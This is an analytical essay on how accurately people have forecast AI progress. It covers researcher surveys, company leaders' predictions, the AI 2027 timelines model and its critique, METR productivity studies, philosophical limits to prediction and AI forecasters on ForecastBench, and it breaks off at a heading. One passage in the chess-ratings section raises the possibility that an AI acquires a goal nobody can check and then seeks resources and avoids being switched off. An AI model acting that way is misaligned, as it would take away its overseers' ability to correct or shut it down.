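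Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equally hard, even though a benchmark score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may soon double from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both.

His comparison has weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to discuss, graded some of them informally, and covered 18 months of unusually fast progress, when any cautious forecaster would have done poorly. A run of slow years would have reversed his ranking with no change in anyone's reasoning. But he has a point against critics who called forecasts like his overhyped, because AI advanced faster than he had predicted on most of the measures he checked.

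### Researchers' dates for human-level AI

The best-known source of longer-range forecasts is a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It asks when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the median answers as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Over the four surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

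Nobody can score these dates yet, but we can learn something from how they have changed. If forecasters have used all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts next. Each year that passes without human-level AI is also, by itself, a reason to move the date later. Yet the researchers' date moved earlier all three times. This is weak evidence, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, and different people answered each survey. Still, it is what we would expect if researchers kept being surprised by how fast AI improved.

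For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses, heard back from about 10%, and got 1,580 usable responses. The researchers who ran it think staff of leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts drew its sample. A low response rate does not necessarily distort the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked the 2023 survey for this and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. The forecast dates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. A version about automating every occupation gave 2098.

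Some of the survey's milestones will be easier to check. In 2023 the researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model (adapt it with further training). According to Todd, the median researcher in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2024.

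On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved another of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If the proof is correct, it came 28 years before the researchers' median forecast. But independent mathematicians have not confirmed it, and Todd notes that confirmation could take several years. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported on 3 December that nobody had received the prize and that OpenAI did not intend to claim it.

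Credit for the work is also in dispute. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related equations with a colleague at Anthropic, accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. If the approach was copied, the proof would show that AI can carry out a strategy humans devised, but not that it can find one itself.

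The forecasts about this problem have not yet been scored. If a proof were confirmed, Todd's forecast would look worst, because he had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. The expert panel's would look better, because its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who predicted the recent progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

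### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders have often erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 well-known predictions and had settled five by September, of which only one, about an olympiad gold medal, had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk of xAI predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code. The fourth came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expected AI to make radiologists obsolete. The website is anonymous and picks the most prominent predictions, so the success rate of one in five does not measure how reliable company leaders generally are.

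Amodei's forecast was too early, but perhaps not by much. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that by November 2026 its AI model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its products and systems. That is about a year later than he forecast, and it applies to a single company with a strong incentive to use its own product. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. The rule doesn't help with their longer forecasts, such as the predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 that Murphy and colleagues report. Most of those dates have yet to pass.

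Murphy and colleagues contrast those dates with the views of their panel, but one of their figures is easy to misread. They first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, the scenario closest to what company leaders predict. Readers pointed out that the experts had instead predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. It would be a mistake to score the 23% as a probability, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid.

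*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves extremely quickly. Todd, who links to the project's own assessment, says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, though its revenue forecast was too low. At that pace, an event set two years after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. Todd adds that the scenario shows what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected reality to run somewhat behind it.

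The scenario's most important claims are about 2027 and later, so its good early record is little evidence for them. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". "After all" suggests that he had come to expect it later and then changed his mind again. Forecasters who update often sometimes reverse themselves like this, which makes them harder to score because the result depends on which forecast is used.

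Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on the economy so far. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal, and he reports that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. These forecasts deserve only modest credit, because large economies rarely change much in a year or two, and someone who knew nothing about AI would have predicted the same. They do show that people who expected rapid progress in AI's abilities did not necessarily expect immediate upheaval.

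### Do the questions exaggerate underestimation?

People write forecasting questions about benchmarks because the answers are clear, and benchmarks are where forecasters have most often been too cautious. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy examined a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes for forecasting AI progress. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. If the tournament had asked only about benchmarks, its forecasters would have seemed much more conservative about AI than they were. The author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

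Benchmarks may be especially prone to such surprises. Researchers usually design a new benchmark so that existing AI systems fail most of it, which leaves scores much more room to rise than to fall. AI companies then work to raise their scores on the best-known tests. Epoch AI reports that these companies have people whose job is to improve results on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who ignores that effort will underestimate benchmark scores, but may be about right on how useful the systems are in ordinary work.

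Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also creates a bias. Suppose a panel predicts in 2025 that AI will reach ten thresholds in 2030, but is too cautious about five and too optimistic about the other five. By the end of 2026, AI may have passed two or three of the thresholds, showing that those forecasts were too cautious, but the optimistic ones can't be proven wrong until 2030. For several years, the panel will appear to have erred only by being too cautious. Several of Todd's examples have this problem, including the forecasts for FrontierMath in 2030 and revenue at the end of 2026.

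That bias can't account for the results of Steinhardt's contests, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament or the AI Digest survey, because their deadlines had passed. Underestimation of benchmark progress, especially in mathematics, is therefore well established for 2021 and 2022. It was smaller and less consistent in the one-year forecasts for 2025. There is also good evidence that forecasters underestimated revenue, but it covers only two years of very fast growth. Forecasts of AI use at work, AI's effects on the economy and public concern about AI have been too high at least as often as too low.

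## Does the error lie in the mind or in the subject?

In 2021 superforecasters expected the best AI system to score 13% on the MATH benchmark a year later, and it scored 50%. The size of that error does not show what caused it. The forecasters may have reasoned badly from the evidence they had, or reasoned well from too little. The result may also have depended on events nobody could have foreseen. The argument from cognitive limits holds only if bad reasoning is the main cause.

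Each cause should leave different traces in the record:

| Source of the error | Simple rules compared with people | Direction of the errors | What would reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mind | Rules do better with the same information | The same across many subjects | Training, calculation, averaging |
| The data | Rules fail too when the rate of change shifts | Depends on which way the rate shifted | Longer series, better measurement |
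| The world | Nothing does much better than anything else | No lasting direction | Nothing |

Rules may forecast better than people only because people are inconsistent, in which case people's errors need not share a direction. When errors do share a direction, the cause may be a single surprise, which makes everyone err the same way even if they all reasoned perfectly. A shared direction is evidence of a flaw in human judgement only if it recurs across separate surprises or in unrelated subjects.

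### Testing them against the record

Human judgement clearly causes some of the error in forecasts about slow-changing matters. Simple rules beat Tetlock's political experts and matched the social scientists, and individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat such rules. People had the information to make a better forecast but used it badly, more often because of noise than bias.

The rules also did badly on fast-moving measures of AI. A rule that predicted no change would have put the MATH score at about 7%, even further from the truth than the superforecasters' 13%. The forecast that assumed a constant doubling time for METR's horizon gave four hours, but the actual figure was about 12. We should expect both failures if the data were too thin to show that the rate was about to change. Someone also has to choose which stretch of history a rule extends. Extending the newer growth rate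 of METR's 80% horizon instead of the older one almost doubles the forecast for the end of 2026.

The direction of the errors doesn't fit a fixed flaw in human judgement either. Exponential growth bias should make people underestimate everything that grows fast. Yet the people who underestimated progress on mathematics benchmarks in 2022 also greatly overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon removal. A simpler explanation is that they expected moderate progress everywhere, and some fields moved faster and others slower.

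Steinhardt's forecasts improved greatly within a year, and the survey for 2025 came close on most benchmarks. If chance were the main cause of the errors, forecasts should not have improved, and nobody should have done much better than anyone else. Much of the uncertainty about benchmark scores over a year or so was therefore reducible. Forecasts improved as scores accumulated, which suggests that the additional data helped, but forecasters had also learned from an embarrassing mistake, and we can't separate the two effects using this record.

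### Outcomes that resisted every method

The best evidence that some things stay unpredictable no matter who tries to predict them comes from outside AI. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of American families who had a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, drawn from home visits and interviews with parents, teachers and children between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers showed them the outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been withheld.

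The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even these numbers flatter the predictions. An R² of 0.2 leaves 80% of the squared error, and since √0.8 is about 0.89, the typical error shrinks by only 11%. At 0.05 it shrinks by less than 3%.

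A model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best predictions were to the truth. The teams also failed on the same families, mostly those whose outcomes were unusual.

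So the error did not come from any one analyst's reasoning or technique, but it could have come from the data, because every team had the same variables. Sara McLanahan, who helped lead the project, told VentureBeat that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variable, and that it was too early to know which. A different kind of data can sometimes help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* describes language models that read essays by Britons born in 1958 and predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. Those outcomes may be easier to predict than an eviction. Salganik and colleagues say that their result covers one setting and that predictability will vary with the outcome, the data and the time span.

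AI progress is in one respect easier to forecast than a family's life, because it combines the work of many thousands of people and some of their individual luck averages out. For the same reason, an insurer can predict roughly how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. But a few laboratories and breakthroughs account for much of AI progress, so less of the luck averages out than it does for an insurer.

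### Skill, luck and the limit of prediction

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, tried to say exactly what a limit on prediction would be. They divide the causes of success into skill, meaning any lasting quality of the person or thing, and luck, meaning everything random. Let F be the share of the variation in success that remains among cases with equal skill. A forecaster who knew everyone's skill perfectly would then reach

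best possible R² = 1 − F.

F is 0 in a world of pure skill, where prediction can be perfect, and 1 in a world of pure luck, where the best anyone can do is predict the average every time.

They tested this on Twitter by trying to predict, before anyone had shared a post, how widely it would spread. They had an enormous amount of data, including how far identical content had spread in the past, which forecasters in other fields rarely have. Their best model explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated a similar network in which they knew everything in advance. Predictions were much better there, but even a small error in judging a post's quality made them much worse. When a forecast needs information more precise than anyone could collect, it therefore makes little practical difference to the forecaster whether the error comes from missing data or from chance.

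Predicting a post's final reach was much easier after watching it spread for a while, a method the researchers call peeking. They object that this amounts to predicting that something will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today. Forecasters who extrapolate AI trends do the same. They project current progress forward without knowing what causes it, so their forecasts can be accurate for years and still give no warning of a change.

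Nobody knows how to calculate F for a system such as AI research. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) calls this an open problem outside a few special cases. It also shows that the choice of measure can easily change how predictable a system appears. From the same Twitter data and the same model, one researcher could report "extremely accurate" predictions and another could report that 60% of the variation remained unexplained. A good forecasting record does provide an upper bound, because the irreducible part of the error can't be larger than the average error that some method reliably achieves.

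### How much accuracy is left to gain?

In 2026 two bloggers argued about how far above the best human forecasters that limit lies. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves argues that most events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather. He relies on a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets forecast American football, baseball and film revenues only very slightly better than polls and very simple statistical models did. He therefore expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting in the next few years, but far better at most other things.

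In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the markets' advantage in that study at 3% for sports and 6% for films, measured by typical error, and argues that these figures only look small. A model that knew which football teams were playing and how often each had won beat a model that knew only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points. The market added another 0.4 points, half the gain from knowing the teams and their records.

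Alexander also argues that sport is a poor guide because leagues work to keep it unpredictable, for example by capping what teams may spend on players. The prediction markets in Reeves's study scored 0.04 better on the Brier scale than someone who always answers 50%. On Metaculus, where most of the questions Alexander considers are about geopolitics, professional forecasters scored 0.13 better. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and looked separately at football games between a strong team and a weak one, where the market's advantage was still small. Alexander is right, though, that the Metaculus result rules out applying the sports figures directly to world events.

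Alexander estimated how much better than the best humans an AI could forecast, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best possible AI would score 56 if its lead over the best humans matched the lead of markets over simple models in Reeves's study. It would score 65 if its lead matched that of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary superforecasters. An analogy with chess gives 85. In his example, a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens. AIs with these three scores would, on average, give it a 54%, 56% and 62% chance.

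We can convert these figures into Brier scores. Suppose the AI is well calibrated and half of such events happen. If its probabilities vary around 50% with variance v, then

average probability given to events that happen = 0.5 + 2v,
average Brier score = 0.25 − v.

An average of 54% implies v = 0.02 and a score of 0.23, and 62% implies v = 0.06 and a score of 0.19. Someone who knows nothing scores 0.25 on these questions. Even in Alexander's most generous case, about three-quarters of that error would therefore remain on the questions where the market is least sure.

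His figures are only illustrations. He calls the arithmetic rough, some of it came from AI systems, and the real gain could be much larger or smaller than any past gain he compares it with. He gives about 70% odds that AI will end up far beyond top humans. He also suggests that some long-range questions, such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, involve almost no chance, because someone who fully understood AI and economics could work out the answer. That seems too confident, because the answer also depends on wars, laws and the choices of a few companies, which even a full understanding of AI and economics would not predict.

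### When nobody can measure the outcome

AI is hard to forecast partly because forecasters can't see clearly how capable AI is now. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Within months, even the larger suite could not measure a new model precisely. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval that The Decoder gives as 8.5 to 55 hours.

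The top of that range is about 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the measurement places the model on the trend only to within about 11 months of progress. Forecasts of 10 hours and 50 hours could both be consistent with the measurement.

Longer tasks ease the problem, but they are slow and expensive to test on people. In the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a commenter expects new ways to track AI but doubts that many of them will use human hours. METR might then be able to tell that AI makes researchers ten times as productive but not whether the time horizon exceeds 200 hours, in which case nobody could check their forecasts of the horizon.

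Measuring how much AI helps people at work is harder still. METR's developer trial shows why, and it is also the clearest case of people misjudging AI's effects in their own lives. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of these a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut task time by 24% and afterwards believed the cut had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

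The programmers expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed it had taken 80, but the measured time was about 119. Specialists' predictions were even less accurate, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine-learning experts 62.

Experience did little to correct the programmers' estimates, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the two directly. A general tendency to underrate AI can't explain the error, because experts here expected too much of AI at work, whereas most errors about benchmarks came from expecting too little. The trial covered a few experts working in code they already knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers or later tools.

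In August 2025 METR started a larger experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. When METR (2026) published these figures in February, it called them unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The experiment therefore missed the cases in which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven more people away.

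METR then tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of its own staff's work with a coding assistant and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. On these tasks, AI seemed to make seven staff members between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But respondents said AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people may save time on tasks that hardly matter, such as building a handsome chart in an hour instead of a day.

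Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

For roughly the same period, estimates of how much AI speeds up programming range from a 4% reduction in time to a 13-fold increase in speed. They needn't agree, because the methods cover different people and tasks. But someone who forecast in 2025 that programmers' speed would double by early 2026 could find one measurement that confirmed the forecast and another that contradicted it. Some of the problem is human misjudgement, which careful experiments can reveal, but those experiments become harder to run as people come to depend on AI.

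### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of AI can change what they predict, because the people who build AI read them and act on them. Social scientists call this reflexivity. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. As a precaution, it released the model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which it had not applied to any earlier model.

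A laboratory might also pause training or shelve a finished model if tests showed that the model was unsafe. Someone who extends a trend line cannot account for such a decision in advance.

A short pause in AI progress would have little effect on the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave it about 8% below its previous path, far less than the measurement error. Withholding a model from release can affect a forecast's score more. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, so its chart can flatten while the abilities of models inside a laboratory keep growing. Forecasters would then need to give different answers for the best public model and the best model in existence.

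Reflexivity doesn't always make accurate forecasting impossible. Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of reaching some dangerous ability this year if nobody expects it, and that the chance falls as the published forecast rises, because laboratories become more careful:

actual chance = 0.8 − 0.5 × published forecast.

If publishing a forecast of 80% would lower an event's chance to 40%, but publishing 53% would lower it to 53%, the forecaster can be right by publishing 53%. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that such a number always exists for an election forecast if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, which is a hard problem in itself.

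The method fails when the reaction is abrupt. Suppose a government bans the system only if the published forecast is 50% or more, and the ban cuts the chance from 80% to 10%. No published number is then correct, because a forecast of 50% or more makes the chance 10% and any lower forecast leaves it at 80%. Forecasters can avoid this with a conditional forecast, such as the chance if governments don't intervene, but nobody can score that forecast if governments do intervene.

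### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this kind of forecasting is impossible in principle, regardless of forecasters' track record. Karl Popper made the best-known argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, so no scientific method can predict the course of history.

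Popper's argument depends on its middle step, that we cannot predict future scientific knowledge. Anyone who could state today an idea that scientists will discover in 2040 would already have discovered it. Popper added that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because it would reach them too late for them to count as predictions. He thought the same was true of a whole society of scientists. If he is right, this limit applies to every mind, not only to human ones.

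Popper's argument rules out much less than it may seem to. People can often predict what an invention will achieve without knowing how it will work. Nobody in 1990 could have described the solar cells of 2013, but extending the price trend would have given a useful estimate of their cost. Steinhardt forecast the 2023 MATH score without knowing which training methods would produce it. Popper accepted that social scientists can test theories by predicting what will happen under given conditions. He was arguing against the belief that history follows laws that let us predict where it must end.

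The argument is stronger when progress depends on a particular idea that nobody has had yet. Forecasters can count how often such ideas have appeared and assume a similar rate. If there have been only a few, the estimate will be very rough, and it will not identify the year the next one comes.

### Can a mind predict a smarter one?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once machines become more intelligent than people, our existing ways of thinking about the future will stop working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, explains the idea with chess. A weaker player can't predict exactly where a grandmaster will move, because anyone who could would be able to make the same moves and play just as well.

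The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this into a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). Suppose a person could predict every decision of a more intelligent system. The person could then make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption. The proof rules out only perfect prediction of every decision. A beginner can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and someone with a good chess computer can predict many of the other moves.

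These arguments also do not rule out forecasting when such machines will arrive. Vinge himself wrote in the same essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Until it comes, forecasters mostly have to predict the work of people and of systems that are not yet smarter than people.

Yudkowsky also points out that we can predict a chess master's victory without predicting the moves. Chess ratings make this exact. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

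1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 0.91. Someone who barely knows the rules of the game can use this formula to make forecasts that are reliable over many games. Similarly, a person might correctly predict that a very capable AI system will find a security flaw without knowing where the flaw is. Yampolskiy accepts this, since his claim is about the particular actions a system takes, not whether it reaches its goal.

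But the prediction works because we know that chess masters want to win. If some secretly wanted to lose, or to prolong the game, their ratings would measure how good they were at getting what they wanted, but the result would be uncertain. With an advanced AI system, the goal may be what we know least about. Developers train systems towards a goal but can't yet check reliably which goal a system has acquired. Some researchers answer that almost any goal would lead a capable system to seek resources and avoid being switched off. If so, we could predict a little about its behaviour without knowing its goal, but not whether the outcome would be good for people.

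The ratings also come from past games and assume that the players' strength changes slowly. If AI speeds up its own development, its current strength affects how fast it improves, and small differences in that effect lead to very different futures. Suppose the time horizon first takes four months to double. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because AI helps with the research, three doublings take 10.8 months. If each takes 10% more, because the remaining problems are harder, three doublings take 13.2 months. The 2.4-month gap is much smaller than the 11 months of uncertainty in METR's measurement of Mythos Preview, so forecasters with data of that quality might not be able to tell which case they were in.

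After 40 months, the horizon on the slower path has grown about 150-fold. On the faster path, the doubling times add up to

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

so the formula gives an infinite horizon by then. No real process would follow it that far, because shortages of chips or electricity, or experiments that can't be hurried, would slow it down at some point. The early measurements don't show where that point lies.

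## Can models and AI forecasters correct for human limits?

Forecasters who distrust their intuition about AI can rely on it less by building an explicit model that turns measurements into scores or dates, or by asking an AI system for a forecast.

### Predicting scores from computing power

The simplest models start from compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system. As developers increase it, a language model's average error in predicting the next word of a text falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

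error = E + A / C^α.

Here C is compute and E is the error that more compute cannot remove. Researchers fit A and α to small training runs and then extend the curve to large ones. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the error above E. Sarma and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that carry signal.

Few people need to know how well a system predicts the next word, though. To forecast a benchmark score, researchers fit a second curve from compute to the score, usually an S-shaped one because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI tested this method by predicting scores after a tenfold increase in compute. His predictions were off by an average of about 6 percentage points for a benchmark that combines many tasks, but about 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel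 in the combined score. The method is therefore least useful for forecasting a single ability, such as breaking into computers.

It also assumes that nothing except compute will change, an assumption that would have produced far too low a forecast for MATH in 2021.

Another method predicts a score from results on other benchmarks. AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, so researchers can give each system a single ability number and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

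score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A system 2.2 units below a benchmark's difficulty scores 10%, one level with it scores 50%, and one 2.2 units above it scores 90%. If a system scores 10% today and a forecaster expects its successor to gain 2.2 units, the forecast is 50%. If the successor actually gains 3.2 units, it scores 73%. Had the forecast been 90%, underestimating the gain by the same one unit would have meant an actual score of 96%. The formula avoids Todd's error of treating all percentage-point gains as equally hard, but someone still has to predict how fast ability will grow.

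Predicting the date of human-level AI from compute also requires knowing how much compute such a system would need, which nobody can measure. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), correcting a few key inputs to Tom Davidson's influential compute-based model would move its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test such models as severely as climate models are tested, and to compare the models' predictions with what happens.

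### The AI Futures timelines model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* starts from METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project published the model in April 2025 to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Two months later, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

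The simpler of the model's two methods uses a starting point, a growth curve and an endpoint. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to two curves, one with a constant doubling time and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Eli Lifland set the endpoint at a horizon of ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The program then adds a few months for the system to become cheap and shortens the forecast time to allow for AI that speeds up AI research. It repeats the calculation many times with different inputs to get a spread of dates.

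We can see how much the choices matter by leaving out those adjustments. If T is the first doubling time, n doublings take

n × T on the constant curve, and T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 on the accelerating one.

In working hours, 15 minutes grows to a month and a half after about 10 doublings and to ten years after about 16.

| Finishing line | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
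| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

The same starting measurements imply a wait of about two and a half to six years. METR's data can't settle either choice, so the forecasters had to use their judgement.

The accelerating curve also makes the forecast depend less on the data. As in the earlier example of shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite after a fixed time, here 45 months, whatever its starting value. According to titotal, a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the forecast still peaked in mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

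The AI Futures forecasters defend acceleration by arguing that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a constant doubling time can never produce. This is a reason to expect growth to speed up at some point if such systems arrive, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right rate. The original model treated the 10% as certain, as titotal found. The forecasters had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but titotal's analysis was that this implied slower growth, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

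In their reply, the forecasters accepted several criticisms and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the problems the two had found and a few smaller ones moved the median date for a superhuman coder, under Lifland's assumptions, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing one coding error alone moved the median by nine months. But the forecasters rejected the main criticism, and now think they should have given accelerating growth more weight than their original 45%.

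They also argue that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The exchange supports this claim, because an outsider could find their mistakes only after they had written down their assumptions. But the median moved by 27 months after outsiders checked the code, so it can't justify naming a particular month, or even a year. The project's final forecast also included a subjective adjustment for politics and the economy, and titotal found no published reasoning for it.

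### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with extra software that splits a question into parts, searches for news and combines several answers. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that an AI forecaster can do research in half an hour that would take a skilled person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A year earlier, the newsletter's author wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind.

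The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares such systems with people. Its yes-or-no questions concern events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers can't have leaked into the training data. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices, armed conflicts and economic statistics. Superforecasters took part only in 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty.

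In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of seeing a superforecaster lead at least as large as the observed one. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equal accuracy, because a noisy test can miss a real difference. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

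A simple trend predicted fairly well when AI would match the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, reports that in October 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Extending the rate of improvement gave parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Survey respondents expected slower progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. It is too early to call these forecasts wrong, because they are about beating the superforecasters, which is harder than matching them.

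### The Metaculus contests

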